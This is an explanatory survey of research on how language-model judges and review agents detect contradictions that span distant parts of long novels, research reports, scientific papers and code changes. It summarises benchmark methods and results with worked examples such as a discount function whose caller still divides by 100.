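According to Wan and Chen, ConStory-Bench's released code counts the subtypes of contradiction that appear in a story, so a story with five wrong dates gets the same score as a story with one. By that measure, the error rate fell by roughly 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about the same again from 50,000 to 100,000. Some of this fall would occur even with a perfect judge, because there are only 19 subtypes and a long story can contain all the common ones, after which repeats don't raise the count. Counting every contradiction removes this limit, but the rate still fell, by 26% and then 31%.

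The judge probably stopped listing errors long before it had found them all, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with long translations. The writing is unlikely to have improved, because each new passage in a long story has more earlier facts to contradict. Errors should therefore increase at least in proportion to length.

As a remedy, Wan and Chen inserted a marker before the last few chapters. The judge still received the whole story but was told to report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages came after the marker. In a 100,000-word novel with 40 chapters, the marker stood before the last four, so the judged span was about 10,000 words, and the judge could also see the roughly 90,000 words before it. If a character's birthday is in March in Chapter 2 and in October in Chapter 38, the judge should report the contradiction, but not if the October date appears in Chapter 20 and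 nowhere later. Wan and Chen then calculated the error rate per word after the marker.

Abandoned plot threads were the only errors the judge still looked for in the whole story. This inflated their share of the errors in long stories, but leaving them out did not change which writing methods did better.

### Can the judge still use distant evidence?

A fixed window reduces the amount of text the judge must search for errors, but not the amount it must remember. To test the judge's memory, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with the conflicting passages up to about 101,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 but did not assign one of them to the intended category. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 or more, so the method depends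 on a capable model.

The planted statements were easy to notice, so the test doesn't show how many subtle contradictions the judge would catch. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge wrongly reported a contradiction of the type being tested in six of them. When a contradiction was real, the judge typically listed it under about four subtypes. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing two writing systems than for estimating how many errors a novel contains.

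The judge and its instructions can affect the score more than the model that writes the story. On ConStory-Bench's open-ended prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a CED of 0.80 with the original judge. Wan and Chen, who used 100 prompts of the same kind and also counted subtypes, got 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model from the same company. The newer model is unlikely to make eight times as many kinds of error, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two groups looked for errors.

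The window also covers only the end of the novel. To list errors from the whole novel, an editor could move the marker and repeat the check, though Wan and Chen didn't test this. Checking ten windows of 10,000 words, each together with everything before it, would mean reading 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 100,000 = 550,000 words, five and a half times the length of the novel.

### Scoring the parts first

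A judge can also read the parts closely and then consider them together. In *Monocle* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had LLM judges score each chunk of a long text and explain the score. A final judge then received all the chunks, with their scores and explanations, and gave an overall score.

The final judge still has the complete text as well as the scores, so it could notice a contradiction between chunks, which would be impossible from the scores alone.

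Wang and colleagues tested the method on 92 academic papers written by language models, because they considered a paper's quality less subjective than a novel's. They measured how closely the judge's ranking of the papers matched a human ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Method, using GPT-4o-mini | Without human-scored examples | With human-scored examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
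| Judging the whole paper directly | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| Scoring chunks first | 0.351 | 0.550 |

Scoring chunks first has a much larger advantage when the judge is shown examples of human scoring. Without them, the advantage is small enough that it could be due to chance, with only 92 papers. Short chunks make it practical to include several examples, whereas several complete papers would make the input very long.

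These scores measure general quality, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the method finds contradictions. The explanations might draw the final judge's attention to doubtful claims, but a favourable explanation of each chunk could also make the judge less likely to compare the chunks with each other.

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) tested three ways of scoring novels with a model, comparing the scores for 150 recent books with readers' ratings on Goodreads. Averaging the scores of separate chapters and scoring a summary of the whole book both matched those ratings better than updating a single score after each chapter.

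Each chapter's judge also received a summary of the plot so far, so it might detect a dead character reappearing, but it would miss a change in eye colour unless the summary gave the original colour. Agreement with readers doesn't show that a method catches such errors, because people can love a novel that contradicts itself.

### Writing with a record of earlier chapters

A model that writes a novel in chapters also needs some account of what came before. A common solution is incremental updating, which produces a rolling summary. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record instead. It first fixes an outline and then writes each chapter from the outline and the record, which has three parts:

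- Characters: where each person is, and what they want, know and own. A new description replaces the old one.
- Past events: things that have happened, that the outline doesn't mention and that may matter later.
- Open promises: planted clues, unanswered questions and expected confrontations. The model removes each one when the story resolves it.

The prompt for each chapter doesn't include the earlier chapters, but the model can search, reread and correct them. The model also keeps a record of the story, and after writing a chapter it changes only the entries that the chapter affects. For one story of 110,700 words, the final record had 17 characters, 153 past events and six open promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the length of the story.

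Wan and Chen compared this system with a rolling summary, using the same outlines and two writing models. The table shows how many contradictions per 10,000 words the judge reported with the fixed-window method, averaged over 100 prompts, or 50 at the longest length.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
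| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, the summary did slightly better with GPT-5.6 Luna, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A strong model can probably fit most of what matters in ten short chapters into a summary. In longer stories, the record did better every time. At 100,000 words, it reduced reported contradictions by 39% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 23% with Luna. The two methods cost about the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A story of that length cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary.

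The rates no longer fall by almost half between 20,000 and 100,000 words, as they did when the judge searched whole stories, and the summaries show a slight rise. This supports the view that the earlier fall came from the judge. No human readers took part, so the results don't show how many of the avoided contradictions a reader would have noticed.

The summaries failed partly because facts drifted as they were rewritten. In one 100,000-word horror story, a videotape harms only people born after a certain date. Dr. Vale says that she was born in 1961, but a later summary puts her birth at "approximately 1963", and near the end of the novel her birth date is given as 6 February 1963. Each time a summary is rewritten, an exact fact can become vague, and the next chapter may then replace it with a new exact one. When the same story was generated with a record, Dr. Vale's birth year stayed the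 same in every entry after she first stated it.

The record accounts for only part of the improvement. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.4 to 9.4. Keeping it but removing the tools to search, reread and correct earlier chapters raised the rate to 9.8. GPT-5.6 Luna went back to earlier chapters much less often, so its gains probably came mainly from the record.

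A record can also preserve a mistake. In a 10,000-word story by Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. A few chapters later, the bishop who gave the order is named Haldane. The model entered the new name in the record, and Armitage never appeared again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and six in the version written with a summary.

NSTAgent compares a new entry with the earlier chapters only if the writing model looks them up. Wan and Chen suggest adding a step that makes this comparison for every new entry. The step would need well-chosen search terms, because the name "Haldane" doesn't occur in the opening chapter and only a search for the bishop or the exorcism would have found Armitage.

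## Research reports and papers whose sections disagree

A checker can look up the claims in a research report, unlike those in an invented story, but a report can match its sources line by line and still contradict itself. This is a risk for *deep research agents*, AI systems that search the web and combine what they find into a long report. Scientific papers have a similar problem when the conclusion doesn't follow from the results.

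### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, asked people to compare the reasoning in AI-written reports. One report describes the finances of nine social strata in China and gives these figures for eight of them:

| Stratum | Households | Share of all households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, upper middle class | 3.2 million | 1% |
| 3, ordinary middle class | 32 million | 10% |
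| 4, moderately prosperous | 144 million | 45% |
| 5, subsistence | 80 million | "the lower half of 75%" |
| 6 to 9, basic survival | not given | about 25% |

Each of the first three rows implies a total of 320 million households. The 80 million households in stratum 5 are 25% of that total, so the shares add up to 106%, even before adding the share the report gives to stratum 1.

No figure looks wrong by itself, but the rows for strata 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 9 alone add up to 105%. Any three of them add up to 95% or less, so comparing the rows in pairs wouldn't expose the conflict. The budget has a similar four-part conflict.

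The wording for stratum 5 doesn't match its number either, because half of 75% would be 120 million households. Zhao and colleagues point out that the report never states whether the strata overlap. If they do, the shares needn't add up to 100%, but then a reader can't tell what the shares mean.

Three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight qualities, and they agreed least about internal consistency. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.42, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for the other seven. They worked from written guidance on where to look in each report. They probably disagreed partly because an annotator who spots a contradiction the others missed will prefer the other report in the pair. The annotators only chose the better of two reports, so their choices don't show how many reports contradict themselves.

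Sections can also fail to connect without contradicting each other. Another report advises someone who is considering leaving a job for a funded PhD at Princeton. It describes the financial and psychological risks, then the career benefits, and joins the two with phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" without weighing them against each other.

A judge that reads the whole report may miss this too. When Zhao and colleagues planted defects in reports, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was comparatively likely to prefer a report with broken logical links between its steps. They suggest o3 fills in the missing reasoning itself.

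### Counting contradictions separately from bad citations

Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TVIR*, gave nine deep research systems 100 tasks and had GPT-5.2 judge the reports. For citation support, the judge compared each statement with the page it cited and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0. For consistency, the judge looked for factual and logical contradictions within the report, and the number it found determined the score. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

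| System | Citation support | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | 15.0 | 88.5 |
| Manus-1.6 | 45.6 | 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 47.5 | 84.0 |
| TVIR-Agent, using GLM-4.7 | 68.6 | 80.2 |
| TVIR-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 76.2 |

The consistency scores aren't rates, so a score of 76.2 doesn't mean that 24% of the reports contradict themselves. The judge may also have missed contradictions in long reports, as the judge of the 100,000-word novels probably did.

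Systems with better citation support were not always more consistent. Gemini had the lowest citation support of the nine systems but the third-highest consistency score. TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 had the best citation support but the second-lowest consistency score.

Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. TVIR-Agent may add to the problem by drafting one section at a time, with a record of earlier sections that contains only their titles, summaries and subheadings. If a number in section 2 isn't in the summary, the agent may give a different one in section 6. A final step renumbers the references and charts but doesn't compare claims.

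Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower for consistency in TVIR-Agent than with ordinary search, which fits this explanation. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish what caused the lower score.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) classify failures by examining records of agents at work. They separate technical faults, such as a blocked web page, from failures in the research itself. In the research, an agent may overlook a conflict between its sources, rely too heavily on one of them, fill a gap with a claim that no source supports, or drift from the original question.

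The conflicts in this classification are between sources, but they can become conflicts between sections. For example, one source might value a market at $4 billion and another at $6 billion. If the agent uses the first figure in section 2 and the second in section 7, the report contradicts itself even though both citations are accurate. If it uses $4 billion throughout, the report is consistent but one-sided, and a reader who doesn't know the other source can't tell that a conflicting estimate was left out.

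### Results that don't support the conclusion

Suppose the results section of a paper shows that a treatment works no better than a placebo, but the conclusion recommends it. Each section can pass when checked alone, so if reviewers each check one section and report only whether it passes, their combined reports cannot reveal the contradiction. An AI reviewer with access to the whole paper could catch it, but may still miss it.

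In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested seven AI reviewing systems on 115 papers from a dataset by Dycke and Gurevych. Each paper contained one planted logical error, made by altering a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system, ProReviewer, caught 27% of the errors. AI-Scientist-v2 came next with 21%, a difference of about seven papers.

ProReviewer reads a paper in sections and keeps a log of its claims, marking each as unverified, supported, weak or invalid. It can go back and change a claim's status, for example when the introduction presents a method as working across many domains but the experiments cover only one. ProReviewer caught more alterations than AI-Scientist-v2, almost entirely because it caught 24% of altered findings while AI-Scientist-v2 caught 9%. The two performed nearly equally on altered results and conclusions.

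ProReviewer detected more errors than the 27% suggests, because an error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and some errors appeared in the log but not in the review. Many of the other misses involved inconsistent numbers or mistakes about the direction of cause and effect.

All seven systems in this test ran on open Qwen models, and ProReviewer's had only 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do.

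### Errors that a model had already missed

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *FLAWS* by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermine the central claims of papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors. The researchers removed those that GPT-5 judged too easy or could find in a fresh session, along with a few that were invalid or couldn't be inserted, which left 632 (7%). A similar process kept 39% of Gemini's errors. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each. Some original papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

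Five models read each paper in full and named up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, finding the error within ten guesses in 39.1% of papers and within three in 19.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it within ten guesses in 21.5% of papers. These scores are low partly because the filtering had removed the errors that were easiest to find.

The scores also can't show whether models are worse at global errors than at local ones. The model that inserts an error could change several passages to make it fit the rest of the paper, which may remove a contradiction that a careful reader would otherwise notice. For example, if it weakens an assumption in the methods section and adjusts the proof to match, a specialist could recognise the error from the proof alone. In another paper, the only evidence might be a table several pages away.

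Xi and colleagues don't separate these cases. A model also gets credit for pointing to any one of the affected passages, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model compared two passages.

### Which errors need two passages?

A larger audit of AI reviewers provides enough detail to sort most of its errors. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. None was longer than 20 pages. Twelve AI reviewers read a clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors belong to 33 subtypes, and the audit includes an example of each. Judging by those examples, they divide roughly as follows:

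| Where a reviewer could see the error | Subtypes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one passage, given outside knowledge | 17 | A sentence divides a whole into 40% and 75%. A citation turns an upper limit into a lower one. |
| Only by comparing passages | 11 | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies and the body 14. The methods describe a joint analysis that the authors never ran. |
| Depends on the paper or the reader | 5 | A sign in an equation disagrees with a general formula elsewhere in the paper, which a specialist might know anyway. |

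All the citation errors are local. One of the numerical errors changes a count in a table from 47,279 to 47,269, which may be impossible to catch because the abstract gives only a rounded total of 290,000.

Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received almost 6,000 words of instructions. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, combines several models with tools for checking equations, numbers and citations. These are the results for six of the twelve:

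| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
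| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Gemini found 11.1% of the machine-learning errors with the short request and 51.1% with the long one. The model and the papers were the same, so the lower score doesn't mean Gemini couldn't detect the errors.

The last two columns, which Zubeldia and colleagues call false-positive rates, show the share of a reviewer's flags on clean copies that were clearly false, not the share of sound items wrongly flagged. For example, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but they also reduced its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

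Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues, which include contradictions between sections. The 3% figure is uncertain because the AI judges assessing those flags often disagreed.

The audit gives detection rates for general errors by severity, but not for the 33 subtypes. The division by severity comes close to separating local errors from global ones. The rates are averages over all but the two weakest reviewers.

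| Severity | Kinds of general error | Found, astrophysics | Found, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle | Typos, broken section references, small changes of notation | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Clear | References to the wrong figure, methods that disagree with results, mentions of evidence the paper never presents | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| Blatant | Abstracts that contradict the body, sweeping generalisations, methods that contradict the experiments | 69.3% | 80.7% |

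Reviewers probably found fewer clear errors than subtle ones because all three kinds of clear error require a comparison with another part of the paper, whereas a reviewer can spot a typo or a broken reference in one line. But reviewers found blatant errors most often, and most of those also require a comparison, so reviewers with the whole paper can evidently find global errors when the conflict is large enough. Each rate covers only 15 planted errors, so the differences are approximate.

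Skepthical's reviews also show that checking selected statements can miss errors. Its specialist modules extract individual equations, numbers and citations, while other models read the entire paper. In astrophysics, the mathematics module found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors in the full review, and the models reading the whole paper found most of the rest. The numbers module did better, with 27 of 36. When the numbers and citations modules missed an error, it was usually because they had never selected the statement for checking.

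### Papers altered to contradict themselves

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) planted 1,164 errors, all of them contradictions, in 257 papers. A model first mapped how the claims, evidence and methods in each paper depend on one another. The researchers then replaced statements at different distances from a main claim with ones that contradict the paper.

The researchers' own system read the main text three times, first for an outline, then for detail, and finally to write a review. It wrote four reviews per paper, and a contradiction counted as found if it appeared in any of them. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions that altered a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this lead came from using a Claude model, since a rival system also improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same model.

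Altered statements were generally detected less often the further they were from a main claim. Authors tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered main claim conflicts with several passages. An altered minor detail may conflict with only one other sentence.

Even here, a reviewer may have been able to notice some errors without looking at another section. People who rated 50 of the altered passages found that 34% didn't flow well from one sentence to the next. But the system's main reviewer received at most ten pages of main text and no appendix, so it couldn't have compared a claim with a table in the appendix.

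Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on real papers that their authors had withdrawn. Their system raised a problem similar to the author's stated reason in 26% of cases, compared with 5% to 18% for the other systems. These papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, and many of the stated reasons were vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 was flawed, which could mean an error in a single line of its proof or a conflict with an assumption elsewhere in the paper.

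## Code reviewed one change at a time

Software rarely reaches a reviewer in one piece, as papers and reports often do. A developer who wants to change a program opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the shared code. The reviewer mainly reads the *diff*, which lists the lines the edits add and remove. A diff may cover a hundred lines when the *repository*, which holds all the project's files, contains millions.

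Some bugs can't be seen in the diff. Suppose a shop's program has a function that returns a member's discount as a percentage, and a pull request makes it return a fraction:

```diff
  def discount(customer):
-     return 15 if customer.is_member else 0
+     return 0.15 if customer.is_member else 0
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The new line is fine by itself, but a file that the pull request doesn't touch uses the function to work out the bill:

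```python
total = price * (1 - discount(customer) / 100)
```

This line still divides by 100. On a $200 order, a member used to pay $170 and now pays $199.70.

A reviewer who sees only the diff cannot detect this bug, because the same diff would be correct in a program whose billing code expected a fraction. Software offers remedies that prose lacks. A reviewer can search the repository for every line that calls `discount`, and a developer can run a test that checks a member's total. But these help only if the reviewer thinks to search or someone has already written the test.

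*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents have an advantage here because a human reviewer reads a diff, while an agent can also read the full file, the tests and each function's history. Human reviewers can open all of these too, so the advantage is mostly that agents read faster and don't tire. Having this access doesn't mean that agents use it well.

### Bugs that people had already confirmed

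*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bugs AI reviewers catch, using 1,800 pull requests that each introduced a known bug. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two very large private ones at one company. Human reviewers pointed out half of the public bugs before the merge. The other half got past review, and developers fixed them later.

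The agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, the diff, and the pull request's title and description. It isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, most serious first, and three LLM judges vote on whether any of them describes the known bug. These are the results on the public tasks, averaged over the two kinds of bug:

| Model | Findings per review | Bug named in the first finding | Bug named in the first five |
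| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |

The best score rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, five months later. Much of that gain came from listing more findings. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two of the five findings allowed, and when only the first finding is counted, Opus 5 leads by just six points. The benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms, so the extra findings could be real bugs or noise.

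Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Bugs that people miss therefore seem to be harder for the model too.

Older agents that worked from the diff did much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, and the best found about a third of the known bugs. Agents also miss many local errors, and missing context probably wasn't the main reason for the low scores, because the researchers had used a model to filter out bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code change.

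### Which bugs the agents missed

Yang and colleagues then used logistic regression to find out which bugs were hardest. The method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 75% chance means odds of 3. If p is the chance that a review names the bug, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each x is a property of the bug, the pull request, the repository or the reviewing model. Raising x₁ by one unit while the other properties stay the same multiplies the odds by e^β₁. This multiplier is the *odds ratio*.

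| Property | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.62 |
| High-severity bug | 1.91 |
| More kinds of change in one pull request, such as code, tests and settings | 0.80 |
| Larger diff | 0.59 |
| Pull request meant to fix another bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.52 |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.45 |
| Larger repository | no significant effect |

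If an agent finds 50% of the bugs that aren't visible in the diff, an odds ratio of 2.62 means it would find about 72% of otherwise similar bugs that are visible (2.62/3.62), not 2.62 times as many. If it finds 75% of the bugs that aren't visible, the same ratio means it would find about 89% of those that are.

A larger diff gives the agent more code to judge, while a larger repository only adds to what it may consult. An agent that looks up the callers of one function does about the same work in a small project as in a large one. That would explain why only diff size showed an effect, though the lack of a significant result for repository size doesn't prove that it has no effect.

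These numbers are associations, because the researchers compared different bugs instead of moving part of the same bug out of the diff. Bugs that lie partly outside the diff may also be subtler or sit in more tangled code, in ways the regression doesn't measure. A language model decided which bugs counted as visible, and its labels agreed with human ones substantially but not perfectly.

"Not visible in the diff" is also broader than "global", because it includes bugs that a reviewer could confirm only by running the program or knowing how an outside library behaves.

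CRBugBench probably contains too few bugs like the one in the shop. Yang and colleagues traced each bug that surfaced after a merge by finding the pull request that had last changed the lines edited in the fix. If the shop's developers fixed the problem by editing the billing line, the trace would lead to the pull request that last changed that line, not the one that changed the discount. A later filter removed pull requests that hadn't caused the bug, but it couldn't add the right ones. The odds ratio could therefore understate the disadvantage for bugs with distant causes.

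### Private code and misplaced trust

The four strongest models did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on the public repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public repositories. After adjustment, this difference in visibility accounted for a fifth of the performance gap.

Private projects also depend more on knowledge that outsiders don't have. Another possible reason is that the models saw some of the public projects in training, perhaps including the later fixes, which can't have happened with the private code.

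Yang and colleagues conclude that agents usually find the right file but often fail to diagnose the bug. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the faulty file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. This is convincing for local bugs, but it is weaker evidence about bugs that involve two files, because the "faulty file" is normally one that the pull request changed. An agent reviewing the shop's code would get credit for opening the file with `discount` in it even if it never looked at the billing code.

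Some agents had evidence of a bug but trusted the wrong part of it. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved an incorrect condition even though a comment beside it and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct pattern and checked the rest of the file against it.

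Running the program can settle such questions, but only 8% of the agents' steps executed any code. In one successful case, Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build a Windows program and showed that a required file was missing from the finished product, which reading the diff could not have proved.

The researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol send sub-agents in different directions and combine what they found. Its top-five score fell from 65.6% to 61.9% on bugs that human reviewers had caught and rose from 49.0% to 55.0% on bugs they had missed, while the cost more than tripled. Instructing a single agent to report more findings raised both scores by at least five points at slightly lower cost.

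### Adding context to the diff

If missing context causes errors, supplying it should help. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Experienced engineers checked 1,505 review comments and recorded how much code a reviewer would need to see to make each one. The last three columns show the share of comments each model reproduced when given only the diff and the pull request's title and description.

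| What a reviewer needs | Comments | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diff | 754 | 50.7% | 45.8% | 33.8% |
| The rest of the file | 518 | 43.8% | 40.5% | 22.6% |
| Other files or the pull request's description | 233 | 42.9% | 38.6% | 17.6% |

All three models did worse on comments that needed more context. But GPT-5.2 still made 43% of the comments in the last row, which is surprising because it couldn't see the other files.

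Guessing is probably part of the explanation. A reviewer who sees the change to `discount` can warn that callers may expect a percentage without knowing whether any do. The same warning would be a false alarm in a program whose callers expect a fraction. GPT-5.2 wrote many comments, but only 7% matched one on the engineers' list.

The list also favours the models. About three-quarters of its comments came from AI reviewers, including all the models tested, and the engineers only confirmed them. A cross-file bug that neither these models nor the original human reviewers noticed isn't on the list, so no model can lose points for missing it.

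Zhang and colleagues then added three passages from elsewhere in the repository, chosen either by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning. They report that keyword search helped some models a lot and harmed others. But the table behind this claim seems to have the wrong model names beside its keyword results. A second table breaks the same results down by the context each comment needs. Claude's average recall there, weighted by the number of comments, is 43.6%, which the first table lists under GPT-5.2. The other four models' results are also listed under the wrong names.

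With the names corrected, adding either kind of context changed each model's F1 score by less than one point. The mix-up is itself a contradiction between sections.

Context may still be useful despite the small effect, because three passages that resemble the diff may not include the one line that depends on it. The billing code shares only a name with the discount function, so other code about discounts could easily rank higher.

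An agent can search for the exact name, and when the same models worked as agents, most no longer did worse on comments that needed other files. But DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced far fewer comments overall as an agent. It reproduced 8.0% of the comments that needed other files and 4.3% of those that needed only the diff, compared with 36.9% and 39.3% without added context or tools.

### A whole repository at once

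CRBugBench suggests that reviewers do worse when the evidence lies outside the change. A test from August 2026 seems to point the other way, because an agent did better when it reviewed a few files at a time. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Active-SWE, in which agents must find and repair bugs that nobody has described to them. An agent receives a repository and a list of files to review, and succeeds if its repairs pass the project's tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully repaired the known bugs in 20.0% of tasks.

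The researchers had GLM-5.2 review two mature projects, pflag and Click, each with ten known bugs. The model reviewed each project in a single run, and then in a series of runs that each covered a few files.

| Project | Known bugs fixed, whole repository at once | Known bugs fixed, a few files at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pflag | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Click | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two methods differ by only three bugs. If they were equally good and each success were independent, all three successes would come from the same method about 23% of the time. The test also used only one model. The series of short runs gave the agent many fresh starts, so it could put in much more total effort than in the single run.

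A second experiment supports the result. Active-SWE normally lists only the files the real fix changed. Li, Deng and colleagues added other files to the list and measured how often GLM-5.2 still fixed the known bugs.

| Files to review | Tasks with the known bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Only the files in the real fix | 15.0% |
| 5 more files | 15.0% |
| 10 more files | 12.5% |
| 20 more files | 10.0% |
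| Every source file in the repository | 2.5% |

The agent also wrote tests to demonstrate each bug it claimed to have found. The share of tasks in which those tests supported every claim fell from 70% with the original list to 15% with every file, so the agent wasn't too busy fixing other real bugs. Judges of whole novels similarly reported fewer contradictions per page as the novels got longer. But a list that contains only the files in the real fix reveals where the bug is, a hint that an ordinary reviewer doesn't have.

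In both experiments, the agent could access the whole repository. The researchers shortened the span being judged but kept the visible context the same, as Domhan and Zhu did with translations. The results are therefore not evidence for cutting reviewers off from the rest of the code. They are consistent with CRBugBench, where larger diffs were associated with fewer detections but repository size made no clear difference.

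They also provide little evidence about bugs that span several files. In at least half of the tasks built from a single fix, the developers had changed only one file. An agent that works through a repository two files at a time could still miss the shop's bug if it accepted `discount` in one run and the billing line in another without following the call between them.

### How finely to divide a change

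A large pull request may change dozens of files, so even a reviewer who sticks to the diff has to decide how much to review at once. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off. An agent that reviews the whole change can see how its parts fit together, but the review costs more as the change grows, and irrelevant code crowds out relevant code. Giving each function or block of edited lines to a separate agent is fast, but no agent sees the whole change.

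The OpenCodeReview system assigns one agent to each changed file. The agent starts with that file's diff, a checklist for the type of file, and the names of the other changed files. It can then read any file, search the repository for text, or open the diff of another changed file. It may comment only on its own file.

In the shop example, the agent assigned to the discount function could search for `discount(`, find the billing line and report the problem as a fault in the new return value. The pull request doesn't change the billing file, so no agent is responsible for it, and the bug is found only if this agent runs the search.

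In a separate step, a model that sees only the diff then deletes only the comments that the diff contradicts. A comment about a distant caller survives, because the diff can't show whether it is right. The designers recognised that a checker with less context shouldn't overrule one with more, but this rule also lets false claims about other files survive.

They compared OpenCodeReview with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on AACR-Bench, which several of them had helped create. With both tools running Claude Opus 4.6, 34% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched the engineers' list, compared with 7% of Claude Code's. But OpenCodeReview reproduced only 20% of the list, while Claude Code reproduced 29%. OpenCodeReview used about a fifteenth as many tokens as Claude Code.

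The pattern was the same with the other four models that ran on both systems. OpenCodeReview was more precise and found less.

This doesn't show that a file is the right unit, because OpenCodeReview also differs from Claude Code in its checklists, search tools and filter. The researchers also didn't test versions of their own system that reviewed whole changes or single blocks. The argument for dividing by file is sensible but so far untested.

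### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

Tests come closer to checking the whole than a diff review does, because they run the new code together with the code around it. But they check only what someone thought to test. In two studies, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much tests leave out.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests in 38% of runs. The researchers then read 15 of its pull requests closely and judged that all of them needed further work before a project maintainer could merge them. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average. People had taken an average of about 1.3 hours per task across the full set.

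In March 2026, METR published a larger study. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or a model had written them. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

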